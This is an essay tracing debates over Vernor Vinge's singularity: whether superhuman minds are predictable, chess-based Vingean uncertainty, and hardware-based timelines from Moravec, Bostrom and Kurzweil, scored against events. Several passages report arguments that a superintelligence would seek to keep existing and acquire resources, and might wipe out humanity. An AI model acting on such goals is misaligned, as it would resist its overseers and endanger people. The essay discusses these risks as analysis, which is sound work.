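Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison because it assumes that creatures can be ranked from less to more intelligent and that none can understand those well above it. He thought understanding depended instead on whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish don't understand people because they apparently have no abstract understanding of anything, a limit our ancestors overcame when they acquired general language. Hanson argued that even some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything that someone explains to them in enough detail, and that smarter ones, such as the common-sense reasoning system CYC, need less explanation.

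Hanson concluded that people could understand a good deal about many possible minds, including minds far more capable than theirs in many respects. As an example, he noted that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Individuals may have a limit on how much complexity they can handle, but groups already run systems that no member fully understands. He saw a view ahead that "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than one that ends at a wall. Writers on the list had discussed a similar question that July. One said that people knew more about 2098 than their predecessors had in 1898, and would know still more in ten years, so there was no point beyond which they knew nothing. Another answered that art as chimpanzees understand it differs in kind from human art, and that nobody should assume people would understand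 the art of a superintelligence.

Hanson's argument defeats the goldfish comparison as Vinge stated it, because people would not be as clueless about superhuman minds as a goldfish is about an interview. The argument helps less with prediction, since a programmer can understand every line of a chess program and still have no idea where it will move next. Hanson also saw little reason to think that any new concepts of mind would be impossible to explain to us, but a forecaster working before the first superhuman mind exists has nobody to explain them.

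Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He also noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine mind equal to a human one, while these commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

Finney used insects to defend a more modest kind of foresight. He granted that insects probably understand nothing, so they are a poor model for a failure of human understanding. But evolution has given them something like a model of the world, and he proposed asking whether it predicts people's behaviour in the ways that matter to the insect. It often does. A butterfly avoids a person as a large animal, and some of the people who approach it are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without understanding them. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman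 behaviour while missing nearly all the thought behind it.

But Finney chose insects that had done well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms on record in the 1870s and was extinct about thirty years later, probably because farmers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs. Its inherited behaviour had not prepared it for ploughs. Insects that cope with people have had thousands of generations in which the badly adapted ones died, and people have no such history with superhuman minds. Finney refuted the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but the locust suggests that the lesser mind may still fail to predict whether the greater one's actions will wipe it out.

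Sullivan went further than either of them in his essay for the discussion. He developed the argument from universal computers that he had used against Yudkowsky in 1996, and proposed that all undamaged human beings and other sentient creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility". He called the thesis very vague and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

Sullivan illustrated this with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square stands for all truths and a branching tree inside it stands for the truths that someone can derive step by step. He imagined the tree as everything people have learned, and a newborn superhuman mind that finds every branch obvious. That mind could explore further layers of branches faster than people can, but a broad-minded person with enough time might still follow it. Sullivan also found it incoherent to use the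 Church–Turing thesis (that a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation) to argue that AI is possible, and then expect the AI to do something no universal machine can.

As in 1996, the weak point is time. The list member who cited Franklin imagined an old 8086 processor trying to crack encryption keys that a far more advanced chip made and changed every day, and counted even a late success as understanding. Perhaps it is, but a prediction has to come before the event. Sullivan conceded that beings who thought a thousand times faster than people might overwhelm them in practice. Vinge did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or compute with infinite numbers. The two men were therefore fairly close on the ultimate limits of thought and disagreed mostly about whether people could keep up.

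### What values and physics allow people to predict

Bostrom and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, looked for predictions that would hold even if people could not follow a superhuman mind's reasoning.

Bostrom's first objection was that Vinge's claim ruled out too much. If people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they cannot anticipate what any present choice would lead to, so they have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. The claim could still be true, since influencing the outcome might be hopeless, but it is a problem for anyone who believes it and still wants to try, as Vinge did. In 1993 he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make events less harmful, though it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

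The belief may have practical effects even if it is wrong. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, Stewart Brand observed that people had begun to treat events a few decades off as unknowable rather than just unknown. He wrote that people in this situation glorify speed and start to regard reckless behaviour as decisive.

Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He doubted that there would be several independent competitors, but if there were, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". A superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and the power to reshape the world to fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when someone built the first one. Under the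 hypothesis, each value defines an attractor, the state of the world that realises the value as fully as possible, and once history is on the track to an attractor, it continues until it reaches it.

The colonisation forecast contradicted Vinge's suggestion to Kelly that people might have met no aliens because other civilisations were too weird to interact with. In Bostrom's view, a civilisation that had passed through a singularity long ago and fairly nearby should have reached us, however weird it was. By 1998 Vinge thought self-destruction would explain the lack of contact better than the singularity.

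A larger problem with the track hypothesis is that it works only if the makers succeed in giving the machine their values. In 1998 Bostrom said they would unless they made a serious mistake. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he treated the task as difficult and unsolved, so a forecaster can no longer predict the outcome from a list of human values. He also offered a partial replacement, arguing that minds with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. A forecaster could predict those without knowing the final goal. This is a better basis for expecting colonisation than the 1998 argument was.

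Bostrom pointed out a further limit in 1998. People might know that a superintelligence was maximising pleasure but be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or what the pleasure would feel like. In this sense, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, though people might still predict much of their behaviour.

Nielsen asked what it takes to predict something. To predict is to give some futures more probability than others, for example by ruling some out. This doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would.

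Physics rules out many abilities, even for a superior intelligence. If special relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is probably impossible for every mind. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen took this as evidence that people can find new limits on future technology without discovering new physics.

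Nielsen also found limits in the theory of computation. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a computer has to work out the output of a logic circuit from a compressed description of it. The circuit can be exponentially larger than the description, so a page of text might describe more logic gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists had proved that no ordinary deterministic computer can solve this problem efficiently. Nielsen slightly overstated the result by saying they had also proved it for quantum computers, which in 1998 most theorists believed but had not proved.

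These limits rule out little that anyone was forecasting, since no takeoff scenario needs faster-than-light signals. Nielsen conceded that they were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Vinge recalled having suggested that any goal might be attainable after the singularity if people could state it and objectively measure success, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable.

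### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge weakened his claim from "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found it hard to object to the new wording. On 7 September he told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge "still likes to use that word". Hanson also accepted that more advanced technology might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about speed.

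The substance of Vinge's view had also changed. He wrote that over the previous five or ten years, a more level-headed view of superhumanity, similar to Hanson's, had come to seem increasingly plausible. He described a creature whose conscious self would be no deeper than a person's. The idea drew on Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a large collection of simpler agents. An agent at the top would make decisions using the work of an enormous society of agents below, and the creature would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. If Vinge was right, people could understand the top agent fairly well but still could not predict its decisions, because those would depend on processing that nobody could follow.

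Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, and he returned to the strong wording in later interviews. After retiring from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke of the web magazine *Strange Horizons* that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". In 2012, Danaylov's *The Singularity and Schools* quoted him defending the term as meaning "vast and unknowable change".

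Hanson cared about the wording because, he wrote, "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried. Sandberg had likened the habit to Christians ending an argument by invoking the will of God. Chislenko posted an announcement of the discussion's results that described the concept as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. He had invented a setting for such speculation in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature confine superhuman minds to the outer parts of the galaxy, which leaves room for characters of human intelligence further in.

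Some participants preferred "horizon" to "singularity". Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, reasoned that a horizon depends on where the observer stands and keeps receding. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that people whose own intelligence rose with the technology would never reach a singularity, because it would always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he kept his own term. He wrote that human flexibility had been enough to cope with past technological horizons, but that this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a person. He also objected that "horizon" implied that the observer stays the same person throughout, and compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which is more than an improvement to the embryo. Both reasons depend on a difference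 in kind, which Hanson and Sullivan had disputed.

On 16 September Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge's concept was too loose to support a critical discussion. A few days earlier, Yudkowsky had already written that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract, and that someone had to develop it into a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. In another message, he said he was interested in "Earth's Singularity", which could be discussed factually, and not in a concept in Vinge's mind.

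Hanson's complaint was fair. "Qualitatively less understandable" doesn't specify how much less, or which questions people could still answer, so it is hard to think of any outcome that would count against the claim. Near the end of the two weeks, the commentator Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One of his results was that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to people.

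### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 2007, before making a more precise claim, Yudkowsky used chess to state the strong claim of Vinge's school, that the world will be absolutely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds arrive. According to this argument, a person could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only if they played chess at its level.

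Anyone who could predict all of a stronger chess player's moves could play them and would be just as strong, so a weaker player can predict only some of them, such as the obvious recapture of a queen. But in posts on Overcoming Bias in October 2008, Yudkowsky observed that a spectator who cannot predict Kasparov's moves against a weak opponent can still predict that Kasparov will win. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in one of the positions that count as wins for him. The more intelligent people think an agent is, the less sure they are of what it will do and the more sure they are that it will get what it wants. Yudkowsky later named this combination Vingean uncertainty.

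Suppose a spectator gives the stronger player a 95 per cent chance of winning, leaving draws aside. The current position has 30 legal moves. The spectator gives one move a 20 per cent chance of being played, another 15 and another 10, and splits the remaining 55 per cent equally among the other 27. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain a forecast is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

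| Forecast | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins | 95% and 5% | 0.29 bits |
| The stronger player's next move | 20%, 15%, 10%, and about 2% for each of 27 others | 4.3 bits |
| The next move of someone who plays at random | About 3.3% for each of 30 | 4.9 bits |

If the spectator's best guess at each move is right one time in five, the chance of predicting forty moves in a row is about 1 in 10²⁸. This does not make the forecast of the winner any less reliable. Unpredictable moves are not a sign of intelligence, since a random player's moves are harder to predict than Kasparov's, yet everyone expects the random player to lose.

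The forecast of the winner requires the spectator to know what the stronger player wants. Perhaps the player has secretly bet on the opponent and, when trying to lose, wins only 1 per cent of games. If q is the probability that the player is trying to win, then

P(win) = 0.95q + 0.01(1 − q).

The forecast is 95 per cent when q is 1, about 76 per cent when q is 0.8, and about 48 per cent when q is 0.5. A spectator who has no idea which result the player wants cannot predict the result better than chance, however strong the player is.

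The spectator also has to know how much stronger the player is. In chess, the Elo rating system supplies this. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An Elo rating lead of 512 points gives an expected score of 0.95, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and equal ratings give 0.5. The ratings come from the results of many earlier games. Nobody has such results for a mind that doesn't exist yet, and no rating covers everything such a mind might try to do. A lead in strength also helps predict the result only if strength affects the outcome. It has no effect on a coin toss, and even the strongest mind cannot force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent. Nielsen's physical limits identify some goals that no amount of intelligence would achieve.

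Bostrom had earlier made the same kind of inference in his track hypothesis, predicting an end state from a known value and great power. The end state is easier to forecast in chess, because any player can recognise checkmate, whereas Bostrom warned that people might know the value and still be unable to work out what a world that maximised it would look like.

### Forecasts about the far side of the wall

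What smarter minds do will partly determine how fast machines improve after they pass human level, who controls them and whether people survive. These questions fall beyond the limit Vinge placed on prediction, but he answered some of them. In his post of 16 September 1998 he ranked the scenarios by likelihood, while calling it a foolish time to bet, and put a very hard takeoff first. He had no grounds for this ranking if events beyond the limit are completely unknowable. If they are only harder to understand than past progress, the ranking is legitimate but needs other support, because people's inability to understand a process does not show how fast it will run.

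Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 1998. He answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question, to the question of what life would be like after the Singularity, but "Yes" to whether the Singularity would be good. In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay from the same year, he said he was not advocating "unknowability", because superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good and bringing it about. He was predicting a good outcome without predicting the steps to it, on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would choose good goals. He later withdrew that assumption, and he now expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. He still doesn't claim to know how it would do so. He bases the forecast on the claim that nearly all the goals such a machine might end up with would be incompatible with human survival.

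Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that the strong claim of Vinge's school, that what follows a takeoff is absolutely unpredictable, conflicts with the strong claims of the other two schools. Anyone forecasting the results of a takeoff has to drop that claim, then say what the machines are trying to achieve and how far their abilities exceed those of the people and institutions around them.

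## Human-level intelligence as an amount of computing power

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil forecast when human-level AI would arrive by treating "human-level" as an amount of computing power, so they didn't first have to define what a human-level mind can do. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a brain, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful would become available. Such a machine would match human abilities only if it also had the right software.

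### Estimates of the brain's computing power

In the early 1970s Moravec worked on computer vision under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his own work suggested otherwise, because the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time.

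For his best-known estimate, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

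1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, a computer needs about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the brain. This estimate assumes efficient programs that produce the same results as the brain. It works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

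Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The two were nearly equal at chess, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Moravec called that fraction plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it. If Kasparov could apply only one part in 3,000, the same match would support an estimate of about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

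Bostrom took 10¹⁴ as his lower figure and got a higher one by counting signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

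In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain, because the retina is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute considerably more. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, each connected to about 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the cortex would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec didn't think counting signals was very useful, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

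Moravec's own figure had already risen a hundredfold. In 1974 he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 10¹². In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Other people's estimates vary far more. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

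### From an estimate to a date

Suppose the best computer has power C at time t₀, and that power doubles every D years. It reaches the brain's power B at

t = t₀ + D log₂(B/C).

In December 1997, when Bostrom was writing, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. For the lower brain estimate, B/C is 10¹⁴ / (1.5 × 10¹²), or about 67, so computing power has to double about six times (log₂ 67 ≈ 6.1). If it doubles every 12 months, it matches the brain in early 2004. If it doubles every 18 months, it does so in early 2007. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. For the upper estimate he gave 2015 to 2024, which matches the formula when B is the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

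A hundredfold increase in the brain estimate adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. From the same starting point, the dates come out as follows:

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |

With an 18-month doubling time, replacing Moravec's estimate with Sandberg's delays the date by only ten years. The method's main attraction is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still get the decade nearly right. But the estimates that AI Impacts collected span sixteen powers of ten, which is 53 doublings, or about 80 years.

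The date also depends on which computer the forecaster means. Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputers in the world, and he thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for comparable machines. Moravec expected that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. In the mid-1980s he had predicted 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. His new forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but he kept about the same date because prices had begun to fall faster.

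Vinge also based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might be too weak by a factor of 10¹⁰. Vinge thought there might then never be a singularity, because hardware would stop improving once its design became too complex for people to automate.

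### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated human-level AI separately from the singularity. He compared Moravec's calculation with similar ones based on hearing and on part of the cerebellum. Together they gave estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, and he adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer. He therefore predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

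Kurzweil based the second date on a comparison between computers and all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s. With the world spending about $10¹² a year on computing, each year's new machines would perform at least 10²⁶ operations per second, his estimate for ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He did not count this as the singularity, because he thought human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He therefore set the singularity at 2045.

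AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billionfold, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption. The date also requires a remarkable acceleration, because computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every five months for $1,000 to buy a billion times more computing in about thirteen years. Kurzweil did expect doubling times to keep shrinking. This is why he thought that an error of a factor of a thousand in his brain estimate would delay the singularity by only about eight years, compared with ten years at a steady 12 months per doubling.

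The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates amount to a soft takeoff. A forecaster who measures intelligence in operations per second will tend to expect one, because the trend in computing prices does not change when machines reach the level of the brain. Bostrom considered what would happen if hardware kept improving after human-level AI arrived but software did not. The AI would think twice as fast after 18 months and, at that rate, a thousand times as fast after 15 years. He expected a faster transition than that, for reasons that computing prices don't capture. AIs would help build better AIs, funding would rise once AI reached human level, and a new AI might copy another's skills without repeating the training.

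### Whether software would follow

All these dates for human-level AI assume that the right software will exist at about the time the hardware is ready, or soon after. Moravec supported this assumption with the history of his field. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers had less and less to spend on each machine, so the power available to one AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Moravec thought this explained the thirty years of disappointing results. After 1990 the power available doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

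Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's methods of learning. He noted that the cortex seems to be a flexible, general-purpose mechanism. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. He concluded that programmers might need only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure, and he offered 2012 as "a wild guess" for when neuroscientists would know enough. Kurzweil also relied on neuroscience, arguing that the resolution of brain scans and the size of databases on the brain were doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil never turned these trends into a date to compare with the hardware.

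Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those problems because they seemed to need a lot of computing. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had, where a faster machine might not help. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power determined the pace of AI progress, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

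Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that runs 10⁸ instructions per second and doubles in power every year at the same price. The computers reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, they reach that speed in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the model then needed a figure for how many trials AI would take. He added that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec had conceded that software takes work of its own, but neither man could estimate how much.

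Chislenko made the same objection in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. He argued that if people could model the mind of a small insect now, and had a million times more memory and speed in forty years, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Getting further would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or programs would have to evolve. He distrusted trend lines in general, and gave the example of calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

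Chislenko was right about running the same program faster, which does not turn an insect's mind into a person's. But faster computers also let people write different programs, which can make a previously hopeless way of building minds practical. Moravec observed that at a million instructions per second the best vision programs were hand-crafted, whereas at a hundred million, programs that learned from examples did better.

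In his reply to Max More, Vinge imagined a 2050 in which no singularity had happened and he had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware.

S = k log H

If H doubles every 18 months, S rises by the same fixed amount every 18 months. Ten doublings make hardware about a thousand times better but improve software by ten equal steps, so exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in what computers can do. Large projects would keep failing because their builders had tried to exceed the limit.

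Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted he had given "effectiveness" no quantitative meaning, so a fixed step in effectiveness could be trivial or enormous. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant proportion each time its makers use ten times more computing power. These are much the kind of diminishing returns Vinge had in mind, yet this gradual fall in error took language models from writing garbled sentences to writing working computer programs.

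Forecasters were still using the method in the 2020s. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, discussed in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, compared AI with the brain but estimated the computing power needed to train a system rather than to run it. She put a 50 per cent chance on "transformative AI" by 2052. Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive from the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain may need far more or far less computing power.

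### The dates compared with events

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer at 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 | Happened by 2005 |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer at 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024 | Happened in 2018 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 before 2030 | Roughly true by 2025 |
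| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by around 2020 | Did not happen by then |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Passed in short conversations |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Between 1997 and 2022, the fastest machines doubled in power about every 15 months, midway between the two rates Bostrom used. In January 2025, Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not including the rest of the computer.

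That card performs about a hundredth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second. But Nvidia rates it at more than 3 × 10¹⁵ for the very low-precision arithmetic that AI programs can often use. That is about a third of Kurzweil's figure, so even a hardware forecast depends on what counts as an operation.

Blue Gene/L had human-equivalent computing power by Moravec's measure, but Bostrom noted in the same postscript that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence had less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033.

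The breakthrough came in 2012, the year of Bostrom's wild guess, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards. They relied on backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, rather than on neuroscience. Bostrom had dismissed backpropagation in 1998 because "it doesn't scale well", but it scaled extremely well with enough computing power, and AI companies still train their largest models with it. These events fit a test that Vinge proposed in 1998. He wrote that a singularity was more likely than Murphy's Counterpoint if the builders of the most powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological methods within ten or fifteen years.

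Moravec's central claim, that AI had lacked computing power more than ideas, therefore looks much better than McCarthy's view that AI needed only theory. Moravec also foresaw that large computers "at the factory" would do the training and cheaper machines would then run copies of the result. But he wrongly thought nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware before it was cheap, and companies have since spent far more than that.

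Moravec's dates for human-level AI are much harder to score, partly because he gave several. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. In the 1998 commentary, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Yudkowsky's essay has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, earlier than any of these dates.

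A larger problem is that he never listed the abilities that would count. He came closest when he compared human skills to a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By December 2026 AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they hold fluent conversations, but robots are still clumsier than people at most housework. Someone could therefore say that machines have reached human level or that they are nowhere near it, depending on whether they care mainly about research or housework. Bostrom's forecast has the same gap, since he gave "human-level" a range of operations per second but no list of tasks.

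Kurzweil did name a test, the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. In his later book, he still predicted AI beyond human level by the end of the 2020s and a singularity by 2045.

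In a talk, Vinge (2010) kept his window of 2005 to 2030 and said that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track. He was also clearer than in 1993 about what he was waiting for, which was creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of December 2026, AI systems surpass people in some of those dimensions but not all, and his window has four years left.

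## How wide the human range is on a scale of minds

A machine that matches the least able adults may still be far behind the most able, so a forecaster who gives a single date for human-level AI ignores the range of human ability. The time a machine takes to cross that range is the first part of a takeoff. Yudkowsky argued for years that this would take very little time because, on a scale of all possible minds, everyone from the "village idiot" to Einstein sits at nearly the same point. Other researchers then checked how long machines had taken to go from beginner to champion at particular tasks, and mostly found that it took decades.

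### Where the claim came from

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky wrote that all humans operate at "pretty much the same level of intelligence". At the time, he conceded that this might make Max More right to expect AI to stall at human level, since a level shared by every known thinker could be a universal bottleneck.

By 2007 he was using the idea differently. In *The Power of Intelligence* he complained that people contrast intelligence with charisma or guns, although both are products of the brain. He wanted the word to cover whatever had let humans dominate the planet without claws or armour. In this sense, differences among people seem minor compared with the difference between people and other animals.

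Yudkowsky drew the scale in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that in everyday life people picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein were bunched near the left, and the line continued far to the right. He had shown this scale at the 2006 Singularity Summit, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had grown up on science fiction, and the right of his scale was for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

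The companion story *That Alien Message* (2008) was about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's. Yudkowsky imagined an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after about seven weeks people have received a single picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives, and work out much of the physics of the universe that sent it. Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Even if that is right, the difference in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein could still be large.

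Yudkowsky linked this to takeoff in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2008. He imagined an arrow marking AI's level creeping past mice and chimpanzees while everyone still called AI dumb, then crossing "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in a month or so. He did not think this exact scenario was plausible, because he expected AI to improve itself in leaps rather than steadily. Bostrom quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and drew a similar diagram titled "A less anthropomorphic scale?" He thought it would almost certainly take longer to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to improve that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

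### What the steps support

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. All healthy human brains have the same parts in the same arrangement.
2. The genetic differences between people are small.
3. A chimpanzee's brain differs from any person's far more than two people's brains differ from each other.
4. The village idiot and Einstein are therefore close together on the scale of minds.
5. Engineers who have built a village idiot therefore have little work left to do before they have an Einstein.

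Yudkowsky supported the claim that human brains share the same parts by listing the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. A reader of the original post on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have those too. By that standard a mouse would be right next to Einstein on the scale, but Yudkowsky needed a large gap below people.

The genetic evidence is better. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand, and a person's differs from a chimpanzee's at a little over one in a hundred. But the comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that a small difference in DNA can make a very large difference in ability, so the even smaller difference between two people might matter a good deal.

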